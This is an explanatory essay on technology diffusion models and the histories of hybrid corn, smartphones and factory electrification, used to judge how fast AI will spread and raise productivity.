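# Smartphone or electricity? Consumer uptake and general-purpose technology diffusion as guides to AI's impact

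## How new technologies spread, and how spread is measured

Technology diffusion is the spread of a new tool, product or method through a population or an economy. Sociologists, economists and marketing researchers have studied it for more than seventy years, in cases from hybrid seed corn to the video recorder. Forecasters now use that work to estimate when artificial intelligence (AI) will change jobs and output, but they disagree about which past case to use. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) reports a Gallup survey from the end of 2025 in which 50% of American workers had used AI at work and 13% used it daily. Forecasters who compare AI to the smartphone see the 50% as the fastest uptake in history, while those who compare it to electricity see the 13% as the slow start of a change that will take decades.

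### Four stages and their clocks

Part of the disagreement comes from using "spread" for several events. An invention exists once somebody has made the thing work. It becomes a product when somebody sells it in a form that others can use. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to start using it. Diffusion is its spread through a population or economy, including the changes in work that make it useful. These stages move at different speeds because researchers set the pace of invention, sellers the pace of turning it into a product, individual buyers the pace of adoption, and whole industries the pace of diffusion as they reorganize around the technology.

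The history of hybrid corn is unusually well dated. Breeders make it by crossing inbred parent lines, and the crosses yield about 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn. The economist Zvi Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, traces the breeding method to 1918 and the first superior hybrids for the Corn Belt, the main corn-growing region of the Midwest, to the early 1930s. Parts of Iowa had a tenth of their corn acreage in hybrids by 1936, but parts of Alabama and Georgia reached that level only after 1948. The gap arose because a hybrid suits one region's growing season, and breeders did not develop good ones for the South until the mid-1940s. Stubbornness among farmers does not explain it. By 1959 farmers in most of the Corn Belt planted almost nothing but hybrids. Hybrid corn thus took about forty years to go from invention to saturation, and for the first dozen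 or so farmers could not buy the seed in any quantity.

Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, measured the wait between the last patent before launch and the first year of noticeable sales for 32 American household products. The average was 8.3 years and the median 7, with a range from zero for the electric knife to 23 years for the dishwasher (1889 to 1912). They list causes such as an inventor lacking the money to promote the product, an established firm holding it back to protect its existing products, or the product being useless until somebody else builds something it needs, such as transmission towers for mobile phones. Products with longer waits before launch also took longer to reach peak sales afterwards (the correlation is 0.68), presumably because obstacles such as complexity continue to deter buyers.

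*Innovation and Diffusion* (Hall, 2004) describes the individual buyer's decision as a choice between adopting a new technology now and putting the decision off. The benefits arrive gradually, over as long as the buyer uses the technology, but much of the money and effort, especially the effort of learning, is spent at the start and cannot be recovered. If the buyer is also unsure how good the technology is, waiting has a value of its own. Rapid improvement makes a technology worth having for more people, but, as Kohli and colleagues note, it also gives buyers who expect a better and cheaper version soon a reason to wait. This reason mostly disappears when trying the technology costs almost nothing, as with a free chatbot.

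The diffusion lag is the time between a technology being able to do something and people widely using it for that purpose. It spans all the later stages of adoption, so the date of a laboratory result or product launch is a poor guide to when economic effects will appear.

### The Bass model

If one plots the share of users against time, the result for most successful technologies is an S-curve: a slow start, a fast middle and a levelling off. The best-known mathematical account comes from marketing. In *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), Frank Bass tied the timing of a consumer's first purchase to the number of people who had already bought, and tested the idea on eleven consumer durables. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, who survey the many models that descend from his, write the equation as

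$$\frac{dF}{dt} = (p + qF)(1 - F).$$

Here $F$ is the share of eventual buyers who have bought by time $t$, so $1 - F$ is the share who have not yet bought. They buy at the rate $p + qF$. The constant $p$ represents adoption prompted by something other than earlier buyers, such as advertising. The term $qF$, which grows as more people buy, represents adoption by imitation. Researchers at first took $q$ to mean word of mouth, but Peres, Muller and Mahajan (2010), in *Innovation diffusion and new product growth models*, point out that it can equally represent status seeking, or the way some products, such as the fax machine, become more useful as more people own them.

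*A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) pooled 213 applications of such models, and its averages, $p = 0.03$ and $q = 0.38$, became the textbook values. With these values, people who have not yet bought do so at a rate of 3% a year at launch and 22% a year when half the market owns the product, since $0.03 + 0.38 \times 0.5 = 0.22$. At 90% ownership the rate is 37% a year, but only a tenth of the market remains, so new buyers come to less than 4% of the market. Growth slows because fewer people are left to buy, even though each of them is increasingly likely to do so.

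Solving the equation gives

$$F(t) = \frac{1 - e^{-(p+q)t}}{1 + (q/p)\,e^{-(p+q)t}},$$

and the fastest growth falls at $t^* = \ln(q/p)/(p+q)$. For the textbook values that means 33% adoption at year 5, a peak in new buyers at year 6.2 with 46% of the market already won, and 81% at year 10. This looks a lot like the smartphone story, in which most people have the product within about a decade.

The textbook values sit at the quick end, though. Kohli and colleagues report averages of 0.0167 and 0.33 for Bass's own eleven products and 0.0076 and 0.2759 for their 32. Small differences in $p$ and $q$ produce very different decades:

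| Average values from | $p$ | $q$ | Adoption at year 5 | Fastest growth | Adoption at year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sultan and colleagues, 213 applications | 0.03 | 0.38 | 33% | year 6.2 | 81% |
| Bass, 11 durables | 0.0167 | 0.33 | 18% | year 8.6 | 60% |
| Kohli and colleagues, 32 household products | 0.0076 | 0.2759 | 8% | year 12.7 | 30% |

The real products in the last row were slower still, taking 19.6 years on average from launch to peak sales. A curve drawn from average parameters is not the average of the curves, and many of the sales series begin years after launch. Knowing that something is a consumer product is not enough to predict how fast it will spread. Hall reports that the clothes washer took over 40 years to go from a quarter of American households to three quarters, while the video recorder took less than 10.

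Newer products may well spread faster. Van den Bulte's *New Product Diffusion Acceleration* (2000) found that diffusion speed increased on average over time, and Kohli and colleagues found that products launched later reached their peak sooner. The second finding is weaker than it looks, because recent products that had not yet peaked, including the mobile phone and the personal computer, have no time-to-peak figure. The later launches that do have one are therefore those that peaked quickly. The time between invention and launch had not shortened.

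### What the curve leaves out

A forecaster without sales data for a new product can borrow $p$ and $q$ from a similar older one. DecisionPro's *The Bass Model*, a technical note by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, recommends this but warns that the choice of analogue is critical. Using the smartphone as a guide to AI amounts to the same procedure, usually without the equation, and has the same gaps.

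Bass treats the number of eventual buyers, the ceiling, as fixed, and $F$ is a share of that number. If only 60% of households will ever want a product, 33% adoption in the model is 20% of households. The note advises forecasters to estimate the size of the market separately, for instance with a survey. A fixed market is a poor assumption for a technology that keeps improving. Bass and his student John Norton later extended the model to successive product generations. Muller and Peres report in *Innovation Diffusion* that the extension worked best when $p$ and $q$ stayed the same from one generation to the next while the market grew. *Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) goes further and lets each technology's ceiling rise as related technologies develop, so growth that has flattened can start again.

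The Bass model also omits price, yet it fits well. Muller and Peres give an explanation from Bass and two co-authors, who in 1994 multiplied the equation by a term for percentage changes in price and advertising. They found that when those changes are steady, the extended model reduces to the original. So if a product's price fell at a steady rate while it spread, the fitted $p$ and $q$ already include the effect of the falling price. Using those values for another product therefore assumes a similar price history.

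Kohli and colleagues call the Bass model excellent at "backcasting" but unreliable for forecasting early in a product's life. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, an analysis of twelve innovations and simulated data, shows that the model's parameter estimates are biased and shift systematically as later observations come in. The past products used as analogues are also a biased sample, because researchers have mostly collected successes. Muller and Peres add that the Bass model does not explain the slow period before sales take off, since its formula has social influence operating from launch.

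Finally, the Bass model treats adoption as a yes-or-no event that is never reversed. It counts someone who tries a product once the same as someone who uses it all day.

### Waiting until it pays

Economists tell a different story about the same curve. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a logistic S-curve to the share of corn acreage in hybrid seed, district by district:

$$P(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-(a + bt)}}.$$

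This describes each district by an origin (he used the year hybrids reached 10% of acreage), a slope $b$ and a ceiling $K$. Hybrids went from 12% to 88% of the ceiling in four years where the slope was 1, and in eight years where it was 0.5. His data covered 132 districts in 31 states, and the curves accounted for over 90% of the variation in every district, according to *Technology Diffusion* (Stokey, 2020).

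He wanted to explain why the three numbers differed from place to place, and his answer each time was profit. Seed companies went first to areas with many corn farmers close together, where marketing cost less per sale. Farmers switched faster where switching paid more. A gain of 15 to 20% adds 7.5 to 10 bushels on an acre that yields 50 but only 3 or 4 on an acre that yields 20, and a big farm gets the gain on more acres. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, the ceiling was roughly 30 to 60% of acreage because the seed earned back its price only on the better or irrigated land.

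Sociologists objected to Griliches's economic explanation. Their own studies of corn farmers had attributed early adoption to personality, education and social position. Griliches accepted that these traits help identify which farmers adopt first, but found that measures of living standards did not explain the differences between states. He also admitted that the two accounts are hard to separate, since poor people and poor corn land mostly go together. His best evidence was the western edge of the Corn Belt, where farmers were not poor but still adopted hybrids slowly. Hall later judged that both kinds of factor probably mattered, and that economic factors alone explained variation across states well.

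Work on other producers fits his account. Stokey summarises a 1961 study by Edwin Mansfield of twelve innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railroads, nearly all of which required heavy equipment. The time it took for half of an industry's large firms to adopt an innovation ranged from 0.9 to 15 years and averaged 7.8. Firms adopted faster when the innovation was more profitable and slower when it required a larger investment relative to their size. Tractors reached the American market around 1910, and their quality-adjusted price fell most steeply before 1920, yet few farmers bought one in those years. Purchases sped up after the mid-1930s, when farm wages rose sharply. In the account Stokey reports, the higher wages raised the cost of farming with horses, which needed more labour than tractors.

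The general mechanism is a threshold, where each potential adopter takes up the technology when its expected gain exceeds the cost. Suppose firms' gains from a new tool form a bell curve around $100,000, with a standard deviation of $40,000, and the full cost of adopting starts at $200,000 and falls by $20,000 a year. At the start, 0.6% of firms find it worthwhile. After three years 16% do, after five years half, and after eight years 93%. Adoption follows an S-curve without any firm copying or knowing about another.

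A forecaster cannot tell from the curve's shape alone which mechanism is driving adoption, and the mechanisms imply different forecasts. If imitation drives the curve, a fast early rise is good evidence that adoption will also be fast in the middle. If thresholds drive it, a fast early rise shows only that some adopters had a lot to gain. The rest will follow as quickly as costs fall or the old way of working becomes more expensive, and adoption will stall if neither happens. A person deciding whether to try a free app is fairly similar to Bass's buyer, while a firm that must first retrain its staff is much closer to Griliches's farmer.

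The threshold account also has a weakness, at least in its simplest form. Griliches, looking back at his work on hybrid corn, described time in his logistic curve as "essentially exogenous". Adoption changes as time passes, and the formula doesn't account for use improving the technology. Hall, drawing on the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, stresses that use usually does improve a technology, as users find faults and new uses. The old technology can improve too. Sailing ships became much more productive during the nineteenth century, under competition from newer ships, and this slowed their replacement.

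### General-purpose technologies

Electricity comes into the argument about AI as the standard example of a general-purpose technology, a technology used across most industries that keeps improving and prompts further inventions. The term owes its currency to Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, which became a journal article in 1995. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg set three criteria:

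- pervasiveness, meaning that many other industries use the technology as an input;
- an inherent potential for technical improvement;
- "innovational complementarities", meaning that as the technology improves, research and development in the industries that use it becomes more productive.

A better computer chip, for example, is useful in itself and also raises the return on designing medical scanners, because designers can build scanners that were impossible before. Steam engines, electric motors and semiconductors are proposed examples of general-purpose technologies.

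Whether a technology is general-purpose affects what happens to productivity growth after adoption. Baily and colleagues contrast general-purpose technologies with one-off innovations, which raise productivity growth only until the market is full. They think generative AI is a general-purpose technology, based on what they call suggestive evidence, and that it may also be a method of inventing, which would make research cheaper. Griliches had described hybrid corn similarly, as a method that breeders had to apply separately in each region.

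None of the three criteria concerns speed, so a technology could reach most people in ten years and still be general-purpose. The categories in "smartphone or electricity?" can therefore overlap. The delays come from the further inventions and from complementary investment, meaning the retraining, reorganisation, software and equipment a firm needs before a new technology becomes profitable. Statisticians miss much of that investment, so measured productivity can dip before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve.

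### Breadth and depth of use

Griliches found that almost no Iowa farmers planted all of their corn acreage with hybrid seed the first time they used it. They doubted the seed, so they tried it on a small part of their land and planted more once they had seen the harvest. The share of farmers who had tried hybrids was therefore higher than the share of corn acreage planted with them.

Breadth of use (the "extensive margin" to economists) is the share of people or firms that use a technology at all. Depth of use (the "intensive margin") is how much each user uses it, in hours, tasks or spending. Diffusion studies sometimes mix the two without making this clear in their charts. Griliches measured acres of corn, which combine breadth and depth. Mansfield had no production data and counted firms, which measures only breadth, so his curves and Griliches's are not strictly comparable. Surveys of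 AI use also depend on which firms are asked. Baily and colleagues compare a representative Census Bureau survey, in which 17% of American firms used AI in March 2026, with a McKinsey survey weighted towards large corporations, in which 88% did a few months earlier.

A hypothetical company shows how much breadth and depth of use can differ. It has 100 employees who each work 40 hours a week, or 4,000 hours in all. Forty of them use an AI tool one hour a week to tidy up emails, and twenty use it eight hours a week for serious drafting and analysis. Breadth of use is 60%, but employees use the tool for $40 \times 1 + 20 \times 8 = 200$ hours a week, which is 5% of the total.

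Now suppose the tool is so good that those 200 hours produce what used to take 300. The company's 4,000 hours then produce what used to take 4,100, a gain of 2.5%. If the other forty employees start using the tool for an hour a week each, breadth reaches 100% and the share of hours rises from 5% to 6%. If instead the sixty existing users move to twenty hours a week each, the share of hours rises to 30%, but a survey that measures only who uses AI would still show 60%.

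## The smartphone

Forecasters who expect AI to spread quickly usually reason from the smartphone, which did spread quickly in the United States. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (2026) has the longest run of surveys. The share of American adults who owned a smartphone rose from 35% in May 2011, when Pew first asked, to just over half in January 2013 and 68% in July 2015. It reached 91% in 2024 and has stayed there since, so the S-curve has probably levelled off. Ownership is lowest among people aged 65 and over (79%) and in households earning under $30,000 a year (80%).

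The best yearly global series is in *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025) by GSMA, the trade body of mobile network operators. GSMA counts people who use mobile internet on their own device.

| Year | US adults who own a smartphone | World population using mobile internet on their own device |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 35% (May) | |
| 2013 | 51% (January) | |
| 2015 | 68% (July) | 33% |
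| 2016 | 77% (November) | 38% |
| 2018 | 77% (January) | 46% |
| 2019 | 81% (February) | 49% |
| 2021 | 85% (February) | 53% |
| 2023 | 90% (September) | 56% |
| 2024 | 91% (June) | 58% |
| 2026 | 91% (June) | |

The two columns measure slightly different things. The world figures include children and people who go online with simpler phones. Among adults only, the World Bank's *Mobile-Phone Technology Powers Saving Surge in Developing Economies* (2025) puts smartphone ownership at 68% in 2024. Counting contracts gives a far higher number because one person can hold several. *Smartphone market* (2026), from the Swiss telecoms regulator ComCom, reports more than 7.4 billion smartphone contracts at the end of 2025, nearly one for every person alive. For the American series, Pew interviewed people by telephone until 2021 and surveyed them by web and mail in 2023, so part of the rise from 85%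 to 90% may come from the change of method.

Smartphones reached most people within a decade in rich countries, but not worldwide. US ownership rose from 35% to 68% in about four years, while the global share took nine years to rise from 33% to 58%. Global growth is also slowing, and GSMA (2026) reports that about 160 million people started using the internet on their own device in 2025, down from 190 million the year before. In Sub-Saharan Africa the share was still 25% in 2024.

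### Why it was fast where it was fast

A person can buy a smartphone without asking anyone. Nobody else has to retrain or agree to a new way of working before the phone is useful, as workers often must when a firm buys new equipment.

Most smartphone buyers were also replacing another mobile phone. In May 2011, 83% of American adults had a mobile phone, and about 48% had one that was not a smartphone. By June 2026 that second group had shrunk to about 7%. Smartphone ownership rose 56 points over the period while ownership of any mobile phone rose only 15, so roughly three quarters of the smartphone's growth came from people switching from another kind of mobile phone. They already paid a monthly bill and bought a new handset every few years. GSMA's figures for the rest of the world are consistent with this. Of the 3.1 billion people who live within reach of a mobile broadband network but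 do not use it, about two thirds own no mobile phone, and GSMA considers those who do own one easier to bring online.

Price also affected uptake. Apple launched the iPhone in June 2007 at $499 and up. A year later the next model cost $199 for an American who signed a two-year contract with the carrier AT&T, which paid Apple most of the difference and recovered it through the monthly bill. This subsidy removed much of the upfront cost that makes buyers put off a purchase. Many poorer buyers have no such arrangement. According to GSMA's 2026 figures, the cheapest internet-capable handset costs 44% of a month's income for the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries, and 76% in Sub-Saharan Africa. Handset price is the largest barrier in the countries GSMA surveyed, and it is growing, partly because demand from AI data centres has pushed up the price of memory chips.

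The networks were also in place. Carriers had built them for voice calls, and the first iPhone ran on an existing one. A few companies paid for the faster networks that followed, and customers did not have to organise anything. Worldwide, the share of people living outside mobile broadband coverage fell from 19% in 2015 to 4% in 2024. But coverage alone does not bring people online, since 38% of people had it in 2024 and did not use it.

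Finally, other companies developed uses for the phone. Apple opened its App Store in July 2008 with about 500 programs, and Google opened one for Android phones that October. Outside developers then added maps, games, banking and taxi services, so a phone became more useful after its owner had bought it. These apps are complementary inventions of the kind that economists associate with general-purpose technologies. But phone owners only had to download them, often for free, whereas a factory or office would have had to reorganise to adopt such a technology. Most of these conditions also hold for a chatbot that people open in a web browser, but few hold for an AI system that a hospital wants to connect to its patient records.

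### When the clock starts

How long the smartphone took to spread depends on which device counts as the first. IBM's Simon, a mobile phone with a touchscreen, e-mail and a calendar, went on sale in 1994 and sold only about 50,000 units. The first BlackBerry, in 1999, was an e-mail pager, and the first BlackBerry that could make calls came in 2002. In Pew's surveys, smartphone ownership passed half of American adults in 2013 and four fifths in 2019. These dates give the following counts of years.

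| Starting point | Years to half of US adults | Years to four fifths |
|---|---|---|
| IBM Simon, 1994 | 19 | 25 |
| First BlackBerry, 1999 | 14 | 20 |
| First BlackBerry with a phone, 2002 | 11 | 17 |
| iPhone, 2007 | 6 | 12 |

Counting from the iPhone is popular and fits the Bass model's textbook curve well, with 77% of adults owning a smartphone after about ten years. There is a reasonable case for it, since the earlier devices were expensive and did little, and few people would have wanted one at any price. But people choose the iPhone as the start because it took off. Nobody could have picked it out in 1994 or 2002, and a count that begins at take-off leaves out the years of waiting that a forecaster most needs to predict.

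The same choice of starting date arises with AI. *After the ChatGPT Moment*, an analysis by the AI research group Epoch AI, counts from ChatGPT's release in 2022. Starting from GPT-3, an earlier language model, would add two years, and starting from language models in general would add decades. Epoch AI rejects the longest count because models before about 2020 were much less useful. That is fair for measuring how fast people take up a tool that already works well. But it is a poor basis for comparing AI with electricity if the count for electricity starts at the first power stations, when the product was still expensive and crude.

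One way around the problem is to ignore the start date and measure how long adoption took to rise between two fixed levels. Gizmodo's *No, Tech Adoption Is Not Speeding Up* reports that 35% of American homes had electricity in 1920 and 68% in 1929. Smartphone adoption rose between the same two levels in about four years. That is about twice as fast, a much smaller difference than "a decade against half a century" suggests. This comparison leaves out the time each technology took to reach 35%.

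### Does each technology spread faster than the last?

Most people who believe this have seen some version of a chart that the designer Nicholas Felton made for the *New York Times* in February 2008. It plots the share of American households that had each of a dozen or so technologies through the twentieth century. The lines for later technologies, such as the video recorder and the mobile phone, climb much faster than those for earlier ones, such as the telephone and electricity. The chart was titled "Consumption Spreads Faster Today", according to The Frailest Thing's *Tracking the Spread of Technology*.

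In the trend lines Epoch AI fitted to the data, the time for a technology to reach 70% of households fell from about 40 years in 1900 to about 17 in 2000, but the time to reach 10% did not fall. Later technologies therefore spread faster only after reaching 10%. This result depends on the sample, since Epoch AI kept only technologies that reached 70%, which excluded the internet because the data ended in 2005, before it reached that level. Like most diffusion data, the chart also leaves out products that failed.

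The chart is also biased towards things people buy for the home. It includes no industrial processes, and its lines show only how widely each technology was used. Later appliances such as the microwave oven could spread quickly because nearly every home was already wired, whereas electricity could reach a house only after someone ran a wire to it. Gizmodo notes that 85% of non-farm homes had electricity in 1929, against 68% of all homes, so electricity spread slowly in large part because farms took longer to wire.

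Radio was an exception. It went on sale in the early 1920s and seems to have reached 80% of households faster than the microwave, the video recorder, colour television or the mobile phone. The shares of households with telephones, electricity and cars all fell in the early 1930s, while radio's share kept rising through the Depression. This was probably because a telephone meant a bill every month, while a radio cost little once a family had bought it.

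The average trend is real, at least for consumer goods that reach most homes, but that doesn't mean each new technology spreads faster than the last. The chart is also of little help in judging a technology whose main effects come through firms.

### Countries get new technologies sooner but use them less

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after invention, with newer technologies arriving sooner. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) extended the work to 25 technologies, in 139 countries, and found an average lag of 42 years.

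Their method separates when a technology arrives from how much a country uses it. Leaving out the terms for national income and wages, they model the use of a technology in a country in year $t$ as

$$\ln(\text{use}) = a + b\,t + c\,\ln(t - \tau - D).$$

Here $\tau$ is the year of invention and $D$ is the lag before the technology arrives in that country. The last term rises steeply just after arrival and then flattens, so the bend in a country's curve shows when the technology arrived. The constant $a$ sets the curve's height. Comin and Mestieri use it to calculate what they call intensity of use, which combines breadth and depth.

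The estimated lags fall from 130 years for spinning spindles to 49 for the telephone, 47 for electricity, 14 for mobile phones and 6 for the internet. The mobile phone estimate has the start-date problem again, because Comin and Mestieri date the invention to 1973, ten years before the first commercial service in the United States. The formula depends only on the sum $\tau + D$, so moving the invention date to 1983 would cut the lag from 14 years to 4 without changing the estimated arrival date in any country. The method also favors recent technologies regardless of how fast they spread. Something invented in 1983 cannot have a 47-year lag in a paper finished in 2017, and countries where it had not yet arrived drop out of the average.

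The comparison between rich and poor countries is more robust. For a technology invented in 1820, the fitted trends give an average lag of about 37 years in Western countries and 79 elsewhere. For one invented in 2000, they give about 9 and 12. But the gap in intensity of use widened. Intensity in other countries falls from about 55% of the Western level for a technology invented in 1820 to about 22% for one invented in 2000. Comin and Mestieri calculate that these two trends account for three quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries since 1820, with late arrival mattering more in the nineteenth century and low use in the twentieth.

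This does not necessarily conflict with *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, in which Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries catch up with one another in their use of a typical technology by about 4% a year. Their result describes how the gap for one technology narrows over time, whereas Comin and Mestieri compare the size of the remaining gap for old and new technologies. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito also found that the spread of technologies no longer followed a logistic S-curve once they measured depth.

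Almost every country has had smartphones for years, but 60% of mobile internet users in Sub-Saharan Africa still connect through older 3G smartphones or basic handsets, compared with 16% worldwide. Another 710 million people worldwide go online only on someone else's device.

### Why it hardly shows in output

Output per hour worked in American businesses grew by nearly 3% a year from the mid-1990s to about 2004, and by roughly 1.5% a year from then until 2019. During the second period, the share of adults with a smartphone rose from almost zero to four fifths. The slowdown began before the iPhone, so smartphones did not cause it, and nobody can observe how productivity would have grown without them. But if they raised productivity by a large amount, the gain is hard to find in the overall figures.

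Much of the explanation is that people use their phones mainly outside work. Productivity is output per hour worked, so watching free video in the evening barely changes it. Phones also replaced products people used to buy, such as cameras, satellite navigation units and printed maps, so some measured output disappeared even as users benefited more. Many handsets are also imports, which do not count as domestic production.

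Smartphones can have a small effect on productivity even when every worker has one. Suppose a phone saves each employee 15 minutes in a 40-hour week, and the employee spends them on more work. Output per hour rises once, by about 0.6%. If phones take ten years to reach everyone, that adds about 0.06 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which often changes by more than a full point from one year to the next. A larger gain would require firms to change what they do, as taxi and delivery companies did when they built their businesses around drivers' phones, but those companies are a small part of the economy.

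Phones may matter more where they supply something people lacked altogether. The World Bank found that 10% of adults in developing economies saved money through a mobile-money account in 2024, up five percentage points in three years. Many of those accounts work on basic phones, though, so smartphones account for only part of this saving. GSMA, which represents the industry that would sell the connections, estimates that bringing online everyone who already has coverage would add $900 billion to world output in 2030. Even that is less than 1% of world output, partly because most of the people concerned are poor.

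## Electric motors in factories

Electric motors raised output far more visibly than smartphones have, but the gain came about forty years after the first power stations. The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo & the Computer* (a dynamo is an electric generator). Economists at the time could not explain why productivity growth had stayed low as computers spread, and David replied that an observer in 1900 could have made the same complaint about electricity.

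Thomas Edison introduced central power stations in 1881 to supply electric lamps. A manufacturer probably first ran machinery on electricity in 1883, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), a history of factory power. At the end of the 1880s, electric motors still supplied well under half of one percent of the horsepower that drove factory machinery, according to *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000). The table shows what followed. Devine took its two productivity columns from estimates by the economist John Kendrick.

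| Year | Electric motors' share of factory horsepower | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | just under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

For forty years, output per hour grew by about 1.6% a year while output per unit of capital halved. Then, between 1919 and 1929, American factories increased output by 64% with 5% fewer hours of work and only 8% more capital. Total factor productivity growth, the output growth that more labour or capital does not explain, had been less than 1% a year in manufacturing for about three decades, according to David and Wright (1999) in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*. In the 1920s it was more than 5% a year.

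When that surge began, motors supplied little more than half of factory horsepower. The share matters less than how owners used the motors.

### From overhead shafts to a motor in each machine

In most nineteenth-century factories a single steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. It turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter shafts and then down to the machines, and other belts passed through holes in the ceiling to the floors above. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work, and designers stacked floors to keep the shafts short. The whole system turned all day even if only a few machines were working. Friction used up between a third and three quarters of the engine's power, and a broken engine could stop the entire factory.

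The earliest large motors took the engine's place. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in the mid-1890s, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms and another drove 500, through the same kind of shafts and belts as before. The owners gained cheap power, carried by wire from a dam upriver, but work on the mill floor did not change. People who doubt that firms will gain much by adding AI to unchanged work expect something similar.

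In the 1890s some factory owners began to use group drive, in which each department had its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors spread over perhaps 40 shops. Managers could stop one department while the others ran, and architects could put departments in separate wings. Coal use typically fell by 20 to 25%, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production, so the savings lowered that cost by less than 1%.

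Unit drive put a motor on each machine and removed the shafts. It needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load, while a shared motor only had to cover the group's average. But engineers could now arrange machines in the order of the work. Firms could build single-storey factories with lighter roofs, because the roofs no longer held up shafting, and overhead cranes could move materials through the cleared space. Machines also ran at steadier speeds, and a failed motor stopped one machine instead of a department.

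In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised what manufacturers had told engineering societies about electric driving. Many reported 20 to 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers. These figures probably overstate the gains, since enthusiasts were describing their own projects, but they are far larger than any possible saving on coal. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

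Nobody collected statistics on how many factories used each system. Devine uses engineers' debates, machine tool design and the growth of electric utilities to infer that unit drive became the most common form only after the First World War. As late as 1926, a General Electric engineer wrote that it was often difficult to say whether group or unit drive was better.

The horsepower share is a poor substitute for the missing statistics. Suppose a factory has 100 horsepower of steam and 100 horsepower of shared electric motors, so that it is half electric. If the owner replaces the shared motors with one for each machine, totaling 500 horsepower, the electric share rises to 83%, although electricity drives no more machines than before. Some of the rise from 53% to 78% in the 1920s may therefore reflect a change in how factories used electricity rather than its spread to new places.

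### Why owners waited

Engineers understood most of the advantages by the early 1900s, but most owners still had good reasons to wait. The main one was that they had a working steam plant and had already paid for it.

Suppose a steam factory spends $60 on wages and $40 on fuel and materials for each crate of goods. A new electric factory would spend $40 on wages and $40 on fuel and materials, but its building and equipment would add $30 a crate, for a total of $110. Someone starting a business would choose the electric factory, because a new steam factory with the same building and equipment costs would come to $130 a crate. The owner of an existing steam factory has already paid for the building and equipment, so they would compare $110 with $100 and keep the old plant until repairs or rising costs closed the gap. This is the threshold from Griliches's work on hybrid corn, except that an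 owner's threshold here also depends on the age of the plant.

According to David's 1990 paper, the best electric factories appeared first in industries where demand was growing fast, such as tobacco, metal products and transport equipment, because firms there were building new factories anyway. In other industries, they appeared as old buildings wore out. Electric utilities also found it easier to sell to firms building new factories than to firms that already generated their own power.

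Owners who did not want to rebuild could add motors to the old factory, and many did so with group drive. They often kept the old engines and belts as idle capacity, so they had more capital for much the same output. This helps explain why output per unit of capital fell for so long. An early count of electric motors would have included these factories as adopters, even though adopting had temporarily lowered their measured productivity.

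A new building was only part of the complementary investment. In 1901 toolmakers still generally built their machines for belts. By 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted 30% of their range for individual motors, but a 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the machine as only a trend. Few architects and engineers had experience with the new kind of factory, and they gained it one building at a time. Many firms designed factories, and their skilled staff moved around, so competitors soon learned what any one firm had learned. In David's account, this gave each firm less reason to invest in learning. Some utilities tried to help. In 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation for free.

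Finally, electricity was getting cheaper. David (2000) estimates that its real price fell 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, 6.8% a year over the next decade and 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. At those rates, power in 1920 cost roughly a fifth of what it had in 1902. When prices are falling, it can make sense to wait even if a technology is already profitable. If equipment costs $50,000 now and will cost $45,000 next year, an owner who waits saves $5,000 and a year's interest. The owner should buy now only if a year's use is worth more than that.

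But the argument applies to one-time purchases, and electricity is a running cost. A factory owner who installed motors in 1905 also paid the lower rates in 1920. Cheaper power also cannot have saved factories much, because energy was a small share of their costs.

The falling price of electricity probably mattered more because factories could increasingly buy it from power stations. In 1909 manufacturers generated their own electricity for 64% of their motor capacity, so switching to electricity often meant building a generating plant that cheap utility power would later make redundant. By 1919 they bought the electricity for 57% of their motor capacity. Buying power removed a large upfront cost and made electricity affordable for small firms that could not have paid for their own plant.

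Early buyers also risked choosing the wrong equipment. Most early factory motors ran on direct current, but after 1895 utilities increasingly supplied alternating current.

### Lamps in homes and wires to farms

Households used the same power stations as factories but had much less to reorganise. A family could use an electric lamp without rebuilding the house or learning a new way of working. One might therefore expect electricity to have spread much faster in homes than in factories, as a consumer product would.

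Homes were several years behind factories throughout in adopting electricity. In 1899 about 3% of American homes had electric light, a little below the motor's share of factory horsepower. The share of homes with electricity reached 35% in 1920 and 68% in 1929. Linear interpolation between the dates in the table suggests that the motor's share of factory horsepower passed those levels in about 1912 and 1925. The rise from 35% to 68% thus took homes nine years and factories about twelve.

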